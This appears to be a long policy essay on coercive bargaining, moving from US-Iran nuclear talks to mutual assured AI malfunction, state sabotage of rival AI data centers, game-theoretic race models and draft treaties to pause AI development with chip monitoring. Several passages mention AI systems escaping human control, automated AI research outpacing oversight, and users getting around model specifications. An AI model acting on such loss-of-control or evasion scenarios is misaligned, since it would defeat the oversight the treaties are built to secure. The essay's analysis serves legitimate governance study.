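In the November interview Araghchi asked what the point of an agreement would be if "it is violated two months later and war resumes." He said fighting had resumed fifteen days after the June ceasefire agreement. Iran had fired on ships before the American strikes of July, which he did not mention, so Washington can ask the same question about Iran.

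His question describes the assurance dilemma from the target's side. In the earlier rule for when a target accepts, American threats have raised r, the chance of punishment after refusal. I<!-- -->ran's leaders cannot doubt that the United States will bomb, because it did so in 2025 and 2026. But both wars began during diplomacy, the first before a scheduled round of talks, and this also raises v, the chance of punishment despite compliance. If v is close to r, more bombing or tighter sanctions will do little to make Iran accept.

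Iran must show the IAEA where its uranium is before anyone can confirm that it has been diluted, but the same information would help a government that wanted to bomb the material. According to The Business Times, military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and Washington now offers $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. In November, Iran told the agency that monitoring could not proceed while the country was under threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Iran may sincerely fear an attack, want an excuse to hide the material, or both. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the most inspection that Iran can safely allow may now be less than the United States needs.

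Written guarantees would not solve this for either side, since the 2015 agreement and the June memorandum were both in writing. The two-day plan would give Iran something more tangible, money and open ports, before Iran had to do anything itself. Washington could reimpose the blockade within hours, as it did in July, but it could not recover funds that Iran had already spent. A fairer version would release the money in portions as ships passed through the strait and inspectors reached the first storage sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA has proposed similar "incremental steps" on inspections.

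Even an American president who meant to keep such a bargain might be unable to restrain Israel, which started the war of June 2025 and did not sign the memorandum. Araghchi has accused Netanyahu of trying to draw the United States into another war. Compromise would also hurt both governments politically at home. Trump has publicly demanded zero enrichment, and Araghchi said Iran should make no concession that Washington could portray as a victory, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tehran Demands Guarantees Before Any Future Agreements With Washington*.

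### What might have happened under other terms

Iran twice signed agreements that let it enrich uranium, and inspectors reported that it kept to the main limits of the second for more than three years. It has not agreed to stop enriching permanently, despite sanctions, two bombing campaigns and the death of its leader. This is good evidence that the pressure so far has not been enough to make it agree, but it can't show that no amount would be enough.

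The effects of leaving the 2015 agreement are harder to judge. Iran's stockpile grew enormously afterward, and Iran said it was responding to the American withdrawal. But the largest increases in enrichment came in 2021, after the assassination of its leading nuclear scientist and sabotage at Natanz, and while a new American president was trying to return to the agreement. Defenders of the withdrawal can also argue that Iran had every reason to comply while it was receiving sanctions relief and waiting for the limits to expire. We can't know what it would have done in 2031.

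The June memorandum failed because the parties fell out over a shipping lane before nuclear talks began, so its failure provides almost no evidence about enrichment. It is also unclear whether a milder American offer would have prevented the attack of June 2025. Israel had opposed the 2015 agreement, which allowed enrichment at 3.67 percent, and it might have attacked to stop the United States from accepting something similar. Witkoff's reference to 3.67 percent lasted only one day, which was too short to learn what Iran would have signed or what Israel would have tolerated.

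## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project: the 2025 deterrence proposal

Governments have already bombed centrifuge halls to keep a rival from building a nuclear weapon, and data centers could become targets for the same reason. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI when the paper appeared in March 2025.

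The proposal starts from the prospect of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons nobody could resist, including some that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. The rivals could not count on that state's good intentions. Even if they trusted it, they would want to stop the project, because they would be in danger if the state lost control of the system.

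Rivals would also have the means to sabotage an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the largest data centers are hard to put underground because they are so big and hot, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research and development without human involvement. A state that started one might turn a few months' lead into a lead that nobody could close. Its rivals could respond in increasingly severe ways.

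| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Find out what the rival's laboratories are building |
| Covert sabotage | Use hackers or insiders to spoil a training run |
| Open cyberattack | Disable a data center's cooling or power supply |
| Physical attack | Bomb the data center |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they advocate an attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims in their paper: that states will behave this way, and that people should try to make the standoff more stable. For the first claim to hold for an American project, China would have to be willing to sabotage it, and the United States would then have to back down rather than risk a world war.

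### The threat as an offer

Under MAIM, a state would give up much less than Arden asked Brask to give up. It could still build and sell AI, and use AI to help its researchers, as long as it did not hand the research over entirely. It may be hard to tell when that has happened. A laboratory might let AI systems design and run experiments while a person approves each batch, and the approvals might gradually become a formality. No foreign government would see the change, and the laboratory itself might not know when it happened. A rival that hopes to deter a recursion may therefore find that one has already begun. In Schelling's terms, the rival would then have to compel the laboratory to stop, which is harder than deterring it from starting.

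To show that it had stopped, a state could admit inspectors to its data centers, let others verify where its chips are, or accept off-switches under joint control. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest using AI to help with the inspections. But the inspectors would learn about the same buildings a saboteur would want to disable, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

In return, the state mainly avoids being sabotaged. Both sides face the same threat, so each can also hope the other will hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang end by looking forward to détente and "negotiated benefit-sharing." A government deciding whether to comply would want to know how large its share would be and who would guarantee it.

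The assurance that sabotage will stop if a state complies is weaker than the threat, because the early forms of sabotage are secret. When a training run fails, its owners may not know whether hackers caused the failure or who the hackers worked for. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state regardless of who carries it out. That supports the threat but weakens the assurance, because a state that has complied cannot tell whether its rival has stopped, and an honest rival cannot easily prove that it has.

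An American promise to China would not bind Russia either. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* gives Vladimir Putin little chance of getting superintelligence first, so he would have less to lose than Washington or Beijing if states began sabotaging one another's projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to preempt Iran's nuclear program. The comparison also shows that the assurance is weak, since the attacks of 2025 and 2026 both began during diplomacy.

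### Would the threat work?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that MAD relies on a clear red line, since a nuclear attack is easy to recognize. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the AI safety research institute MIRI, David Abecassis compares the proposal with the standard conditions for deterrence and finds that it falls short. Abecassis also warns that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

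Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if those projections prove too optimistic. They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, whereas a recursion could take place in the same data center as ordinary commercial work, so a rival could mistake ordinary work for a recursion or miss a real one.

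Critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument doesn't require that much damage, because disabling a few very large data centers could delay the leading project. The length of the delay would depend on whether the project could move to other computers, which its rivals might not know until after they attacked.

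Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, worry that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early and start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates this danger, and that agreed steps of escalation would make it easier to manage. They are probably right that governments would spy on rival laboratories and prepare cyberattacks even without a doctrine, but it is less clear that governments would also plan to bomb data centers. Researchers also disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous, and Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make the strategic balance more stable.

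The most damaging objection concerns a leader who decides to race anyway. Rehman and his co-authors point out that a state which halts its program loses about as much as a state whose program is sabotaged. A small calculation shows why this matters. Let G be what the leader gains if its project succeeds, s the chance that sabotage stops it, X any further harm that sabotage does, and B what the leader receives for stopping. Racing is the better choice when

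(1 − s)G − sX > B.

Suppose G is 100 and s is 0.7. If X and B are both zero, racing is worth 30 and stopping is worth nothing, so the leader races even though it will probably fail. If sabotage does a further 20 of harm (X) and stopping brings 20 in shared benefits (B), racing is worth 16 and the leader stops. Benefit-sharing is therefore much more important to the proposal than its place in the conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests.

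Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research. Its refusal to negotiate would also confirm its intentions, and other states could then consider stronger measures. They doubt that any state would race whatever the consequences if it expected this response. Mazarr thinks the threat of attack could instead encourage a state to race, because if it reached superintelligence before anyone attacked, it could then prevent the attack.

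### Attack early or accept weakness

A state that is falling behind has to decide what to do if deterrence fails. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, model this choice by giving the weaker state a loss of c if it attacks preventively and a larger loss, V, if its rival dominates it. If the weaker state were certain of being dominated, it would therefore rather attack early.

In practice it is not certain of this, nor that an attack would work. Let x be the chance that the leader will dominate it, and s the chance that an attack stops the project. Waiting then has an expected cost of xV, and attacking has an expected cost of c + (1 − s)xV. The weaker state attacks when

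c < sxV.

In the invented figures below, Arden leads the AI race, V is 100 and c is 30.

| What Brask believes | x | s | Cost of waiting | Cost of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden may never achieve dominance | 0.15 | 0.9 | 15 | 31.5 |
| Dominance is likely and Arden's data centers are exposed | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 | 35 |
| Dominance is likely and Arden has protected its data centers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50 | 60 |

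In the last row, Brask waits because its attack would probably fail, but it expects to lose half of everything it values. If Brask foresees this, it has a reason to attack earlier, while the data centers are still exposed. Japan's shrinking fuel stock gave it a similar reason to attack in 1941.

Much therefore depends on x, and people disagree widely about it. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, because the leader would have to be able to survive its rivals' retaliation. They add that a frightened government might attack even if its fears were mistaken. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones. But CNAS (2026), an American think tank, finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't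 dominate China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. If China sees AI mainly as a way to improve its economy, it has less reason to attack early, though its view could change.

### RAND's models of a two-country race

The discussion so far has considered only one side's choice of whether to attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, models a race in which the United States and China each choose whether to sabotage the other. The first version of the model is a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The two countries get the most economic growth if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The equilibrium, the outcome in which neither country gains by changing only its own choice, is therefore mutual sabotage.

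The payoffs in this table are invented, but the first column of numbers has the same structure.

| What the two sides do | Arden's payoff | Arden's payoff if sabotage also risks a shared disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Only Arden sabotages | 4 | 2 |
| Only Brask sabotages | 0 | −2 |
| Both sabotage | 1 | −1 |

Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each addition makes the race less stable. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising because Jervis and others expected repetition to help rivals cooperate.

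One possible reason is that a breakthrough could make one side permanently dominant, so that it need not fear retaliation. Suppose each round's payoff counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Cooperating forever is then worth 30 to Arden. If Arden cheats, it gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, because the two sides then sabotage each other forever. That is worth only 13, so Arden cooperates. But if one round of cheating has a probability w of making Arden permanently dominant, after which it gets 8 a round, cheating is worth 13 + 63w. This exceeds 30 when w is above about 27 percent, so Arden cheats.

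Root's last extension includes risks that both countries share, such as losing control of AI or letting dangerous systems spread. These could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. The second column of payoffs shows how this might happen, by turning the race into Rousseau's stag hunt. Sabotage by either side makes both rush and cut corners on safety, which lowers each side's payoff by 2. Arden now prefers to cooperate if Brask does, because 3 is better than 2, but still prefers sabotage if Brask sabotages, because −1 is better than −2.

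*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that the type of game depends on the probability of catastrophe. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* more pessimistically argues that states may race even when they know the technology is unsafe, because certain defeat looks worse. In the table, this is the position of a side that expects its rival to sabotage. Shared danger gives both sides a reason to cooperate, but neither will do so without some confidence in the other.

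These models leave out anyone who could upset a bargain between two governments. Private companies run the leading American projects, and other countries could commit their own sabotage. The models are more useful for identifying which beliefs would make cooperation possible than for predicting what Washington or Beijing will do.

### Promising not to use an advantage

The leading country could build that confidence by promising not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest call this "restraint" and ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. In their view, restraint also serves American interests, because a preventive war would do great harm to the United States too.

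A believable promise that Arden won't use its advantage could keep Brask from attacking, even if some doubt remains. In the second row of the earlier table, x, the probability Brask assigns to Arden using its advantage, falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Brask's expected loss is then 25 if it waits and 32.5 if it attacks, so it waits.

The promise is still hard to make credibly. Penalties that look severe today may seem trivial to a government that AI has made far richer and stronger. The officials who made the promise may also leave office, or change their minds once they have the power to break it.

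In the model, a penalty for breaking the promise works only if it at least equals what an aggressive leader would gain by dominating its rival. If that gain is 80, a loss of reputation worth 50 is not enough. Spending 50 at the start to show good intentions also fails, because an aggressive leader would spend the same amount to avoid an early war and still gain 80 later, so the rival learns nothing. A deposit that the leader recovers only by keeping its word is more promising, if it is large enough.

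| Mechanism | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model specifications | Developers write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI should behave | Users can often get around such rules, and a secret system might not have them |
| War powers | The president has to consult Congress before a first strike | Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary |
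| Escrow | The United States keeps AI chips in a country it does not control and uses them remotely | A dominant United States might take them back by force |
| Active shields | Weapons work only after an enemy attacks, or shut down in an enemy's airspace | Someone could fool the sensors, or use other weapons |
| Automatic degradation | An American first strike shuts down some of America's own key systems | A false alarm could trigger the shutdown, and new systems might lack it |

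Patell and Guest think the United States could start on the first two soon, and that several weak measures together might be enough if its rivals are uncertain about its intentions. Even these would need careful drafting. A 2014 war powers bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a quick strike by AI-derived weapons.

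The last three mechanisms are speculative and far from anything governments now consider. Automatic degradation has a partial precedent in the 2015 Iran agreement's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, but Iran faced a penalty imposed by others, whereas the United States would be building one against itself.

Restraint measures could also alarm the people they are supposed to reassure. If the Pentagon suddenly rewrote its rules on autonomous weapons, a rival might conclude that the Pentagon knew of a breakthrough. Patell and Guest also warn that the ability to make binding promises could invite coercion. If the United States could permanently prevent its AI from violating another country's sovereignty, an adversary could demand that it also prevent its AI from helping an ally. They suggest looking for mechanisms that suit only reasonable demands. That may be difficult because, as they acknowledge,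 technology for locking a good principle into an AI could also lock in a bad one.

### Restraint without the threat of sabotage

Mazarr proposes dropping the threat of sabotage altogether. Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They could then work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that these promises would not be enough alone, so the United States would also gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, and does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

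The two approaches differ most over protecting data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain by striking first. He says this is closer to the real logic of MAD, which kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack.

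Mazarr's plan depends on AI advancing gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough gives one country control over the others. A government that falls behind would then have time to catch up, so it would risk little by promising not to attack. If AI systems that improve themselves could produce a decisive lead within months, keeping that promise would be much more dangerous. Mazarr accepts that leaders might behave differently if they expected such a breakthrough, though he thinks neither government expects one now.

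Hiding data centers also makes it harder for a rival to know what is happening inside them. A government that loses track of a large AI project may assume the worst, and negotiated limits on training would be much harder to verify if inspectors could not find the computers.

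## Draft agreements to pause AI development: terms, exits and how long they could hold

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several conditional offers to pause AI development. The three below differ most in when development would stop: immediately, when AI nears a danger threshold, or on a timetable.

### A limit on training, starting now

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) offer a complete treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty and press every other country to join.

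The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps computers carry out while adjusting a model's internal settings. The limit applies to the total number of operations, so a few chips running for months can use up as much of it as many chips running for a day.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an agreed list |
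| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception for something like self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The main limit is below what leading developers were already using when the draft appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the draft, people could still use those models, and companies could keep their chips and sell access to existing AI. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could also continue.

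Research that makes general AI more capable would have to stop, because better methods would otherwise undo the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after little more than four years, a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what took 10²⁴ when the treaty began. The ban would cover work on more efficient training methods and the design of faster AI chips.

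Both countries would face the same limit, but the United States would give up its lead and China would give up the chance to overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors can't see a training run from outside, so the treaty's first controls are on chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take a week to perform 10²² FLOP or two years to perform 10²⁴.

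Under the proposed schedule, monitoring begins on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100s, by the tenth day for those above 1,000, and by the hundredth day for those above 100. Scher and colleagues expect that finding the smallest clusters will take two years, but their treaty text gives each country only 120 days to register them all. A government could therefore be in breach after four months even if it hid nothing.

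China would also have to declare chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Scher and colleagues put the number at 100,000 to 1 million H100s. Admitting to concealment can convince the other side that more is hidden, as Iraq found in 1995. An amnesty for chips declared on time would make admitting to them safer.

A country that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. But approval would require consensus on an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch had tried to remove a similar veto over punishments in 1946. Each country would still receive all the technical body's data and could use its own spies and satellites. But if a country strongly suspected a hidden site based on this evidence and the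 other government vetoed an inspection, it would have few peaceful ways to settle the matter.

### Countries that refuse to join

Members would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to any country that stayed out. If that country worked toward superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. They could do the same to a member that cheated. The draft treats such attacks as self-defense, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

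MAIM relies on a similar threat, but the draft adds more assurances. An attacker would have to announce which activities it was targeting and what conditions would end the attack, and stop once they were met. It could not use the attack to overthrow a government or take territory. The Executive Council would review each attack afterward, though the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

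A smaller country might not find joining ruinous, since it could keep using existing AI and might receive security benefits and access to shared computing. But it would have little say, because the United States and China could amend the treaty between themselves. To leave, it would have to give twelve months' notice and cite extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would also have to send its large chip clusters and chip-making machines abroad or permanently disable them. Members could still attack it afterward if they had credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence. A government that already distrusted both powers would have good reason to bargain for a vote before signing.

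Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not ready for such a treaty and sketch a gradual route to it. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs, with binding limits to come later.

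### A treaty that waits for danger

An opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposes a treaty that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump could sign now but that would restrict development only if models came close to causing a global threat. An international network of AI safety institutes, including Chinese ones, would decide when that had happened.

Governments could sign such a deal without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive. An official who thinks it is ten years away could expect to give up nothing for most of that time, while one who thinks it is two years away would get a commitment before it was needed. The article also proposes that, after a deal, equal controls on computing power for both countries replace the American restrictions on hardware for China. China would therefore benefit early, while the United States would get a promise of later restraint in return. If China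 broke that promise, the United States could not easily recover the chips.

The treaty's success would depend on recognizing the threshold in time. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit AI by what it can do, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The first clear evidence that a model is dangerous might therefore come after it exists. The first country told to stop would probably be the leader, at the time when it had the most to gain from disputing that the model was dangerous.

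### Plan A

The third proposal is Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as summarized in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause AI development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power and makes its research transparent, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and all training takes place in audited clusters.

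Under this timetable, both countries would have much more capable AI before they stopped, and six years to practice inspections before they had to rely on them. But AI that capable could do much of the research for a breakout. If AI reached that level well before 2035, the governments would have to start the pause earlier or let the danger grow.

| Proposal | What each side gives up | When | What it gets in return |
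|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Large training runs, research toward more capable general AI, and secrecy about its chips | From the start, with larger chip clusters first | The same limits on its rival, inspections of its rival, and continued use of existing AI |
| Conditional treaty | Development that the safety institutes judge unsafe | When models approach the threshold | The same promise from its rival and, for China, an end to one-sided hardware controls |
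| Plan A | Racing, then five years of frontier development | From 2029, then from 2035 to 2040 | The same restraint from its rival, and expert-level AI before the pause |

### Deciding when to start again

In July 2026 Finke examined how agreements to pause AI development should end. He surveyed the Washington Naval Treaty, the START and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties, two treaties on nuclear weapons in general, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the agreements to protect the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mainly cover early withdrawal by individual countries.

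A compute limit needs a relaxation condition, which states when the parties will loosen the limit, because their reason for it may disappear. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. He ranks accuracy first, meaning how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safer to develop. Next, in order, are how much sovereignty it leaves the parties, its verifiability (whether everyone can tell when the parties have met it) and precedent (whether earlier treaties have successfully used something like it).

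| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed date for ending a pause is easy to check, but reaching it doesn't show that AI has become safer. Progress in safety is the better reason to resume, but it is hard to measure. Finke gives an example in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Countries that relied on the first result to loosen a treaty's limits would have done so too soon.

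Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits on AI development. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. The parties would then vote on them, because an organization that could impose conditions might be stricter or laxer than some governments would accept. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limits for two years or end them.

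The party most eager to resume would have an advantage in those talks, because it could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Fearon's model of holding out applies here, since parties have more reason to hold out over conditions that might last for decades. Making the two-year extension automatic would weaken this tactic but also make the agreement harder to leave.

### Four months' notice

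Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. His example is a country outside the agreement that was far behind but acquires enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center for them. Members would need to be free of the limit before that country caught up. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so with a longer notice period, members could still be bound by the limit when the outsider passed them. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

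That reasoning protects a member from outsiders more than from other members. Unlike Japan in 1934, which needed years to build new battleships, a country leaving an AI agreement might already have the data centers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so the notice period would be most of the time the other members had to respond.

An easy exit makes signing safer for each government but gives it less reason to trust the others. Suppose Arden and Brask agree to a pause that is worth 50 to Arden if both keep it. There is a 10 percent chance of an emergency, such as a breakthrough by an outsider, in which Arden would lose 600 by staying in. If there is no emergency, Brask may leave to gain an advantage, and Arden would then lose 100.

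| Exit rule | Chance that Brask leaves to gain an advantage | Cost to Arden of an emergency | Value of signing to Arden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 0% | 600 | −15 |
| Easy exit, and Arden trusts Brask | 10% | 0 | 31.5 |
| Easy exit, and Arden doesn't trust Brask | 40% | 0 | −9 |
| Costly exit | 10% | 100 | 21.5 |

With no exit, the small chance of disaster is enough to make Arden refuse. An easy exit solves that problem, but if Arden distrusts Brask, it refuses because Brask could leave just as easily. An exit with a penalty can address both concerns, because Arden would accept the penalty in an emergency but Brask would not accept it for a small advantage. The draft treaty sets a very severe penalty by requiring a departing country to give up its large chip clusters. This might deter opportunists, but a government facing a real emergency could cheat secretly instead of giving notice.

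### Gan's test of whether a pause can last

A pause may also fail even while both countries still want it. Gan models two countries that have stopped developing more capable AI, one of them six months behind the other. Either could secretly resume development. Monitoring might detect this in time for the other to respond, but monitoring costs money.

Let C be what a country gets if both keep to the pause, T what it gets from a successful breakout, and R what it gets from an open race. Gan sets these at 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0. Monitoring of intensity m produces, on average, m findings a month against a country that is cheating. If the response window is w months, the chance that a cheater escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−mw). A cheater that is caught in time ends up in an open race, because its rival restarts. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

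C ≥ R + e^(−mw)(T − R),

which means that m has to be at least

ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w = 0.383/w.

If monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers a country's payoff by 27m, the country will also accept the agreement only if 27m is no more than C − R, its gain of 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months.

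At the start, the window is 12 months. The trailing country is only six months behind, but catching up with a rival that has stopped takes longer than that, because at first 81 percent of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A country that broke out after two years would have 16 times its original computing power, and its own research would go four times as fast. Copying would not speed up in the same way, so the window would fall by about half rather than three-quarters.

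| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The window passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would cost each country more than it gains from the pause. The gap between their best AI systems would still be the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only that gap would miss the growing danger.

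### What would lengthen the pause

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The country behind has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

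Shared safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable. Each country is then willing to pay more for monitoring and has less to gain by cheating. The model stops applying at month 31.8 of Gan's 36-month pause, when a secret program could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, deterring a breakout costs 1.72 on the first day, already more than the gain of 1.5.

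These months are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and took other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Changing the inputs changes the results a lot. In that scenario, an open race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. If governments believed that, the leader would at first rather stay paused than join a race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Cooperation would then be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less deadly.

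Even in the favorable cases, monitoring that is just enough to deter a breakout would catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time. That is enough in the model because a cheater loses so much when caught. To limit the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent, a government would need about 0.19 findings a month at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for. Governments that feared extinction would probably pay more than Gan assumes, but they would also want a much lower chance of failure.

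The model's most useful lesson for Plan A is that limiting new chips during a pause would slow the loss of response time. Gan's example pauses when AI has just automated machine learning engineering, an earlier stage than in Plan A, so its dates don't carry over directly. But if computing power kept doubling every six months through a five-year pause, it would grow about a thousandfold. The draft treaty bans research on better chips and puts new ones under monitoring, but it doesn't stop production.

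### Who gains most by breaking out first

The same model gives a simple measure of the first defector's advantage over staying in:

e^(−mw)(T − R) − (C − R).

With monitoring at 0.05 findings a month, breaking out at the start leaves the defector 0.29 worse off. Breaking out after two years leaves it 0.15 better off because the window is shorter. Raising the value of a successful breakout from 3.2 to 5 has an even larger effect, leaving the defector 0.70 better off even if it breaks out at the start.

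The draft treaty probably gives the first defector the smallest advantage. It stops development furthest from superintelligence, so a defector would need to make a lot of progress to gain a decisive lead, and other countries would already know where most of its chips were. The conditional treaty gives a defector the largest advantage, because countries don't stop until AI is close to being dangerous, and each may have built up a large stock of chips by then. Plan A also stops late, but its audits and open research would make it harder to build a secret lead.

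An immediate pause may be the safest treaty to keep, but also the hardest to get governments to sign. A government that does not yet see any danger from AI gains little from pausing now, so in the model C is close to R. It will then pay for little monitoring, and even a modest prize can tempt it to cheat.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing AI chips and shutting down their production, after which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because it would mean losing too much of value, namely the benefits of current AI. Another way to reduce a defector's advantage is to build the limits into the chips. In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe chips with a secure processor that could provide proof of how they had been used or block forbidden programs. A defector would then have to get around the controls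 in its own chips before it could start.

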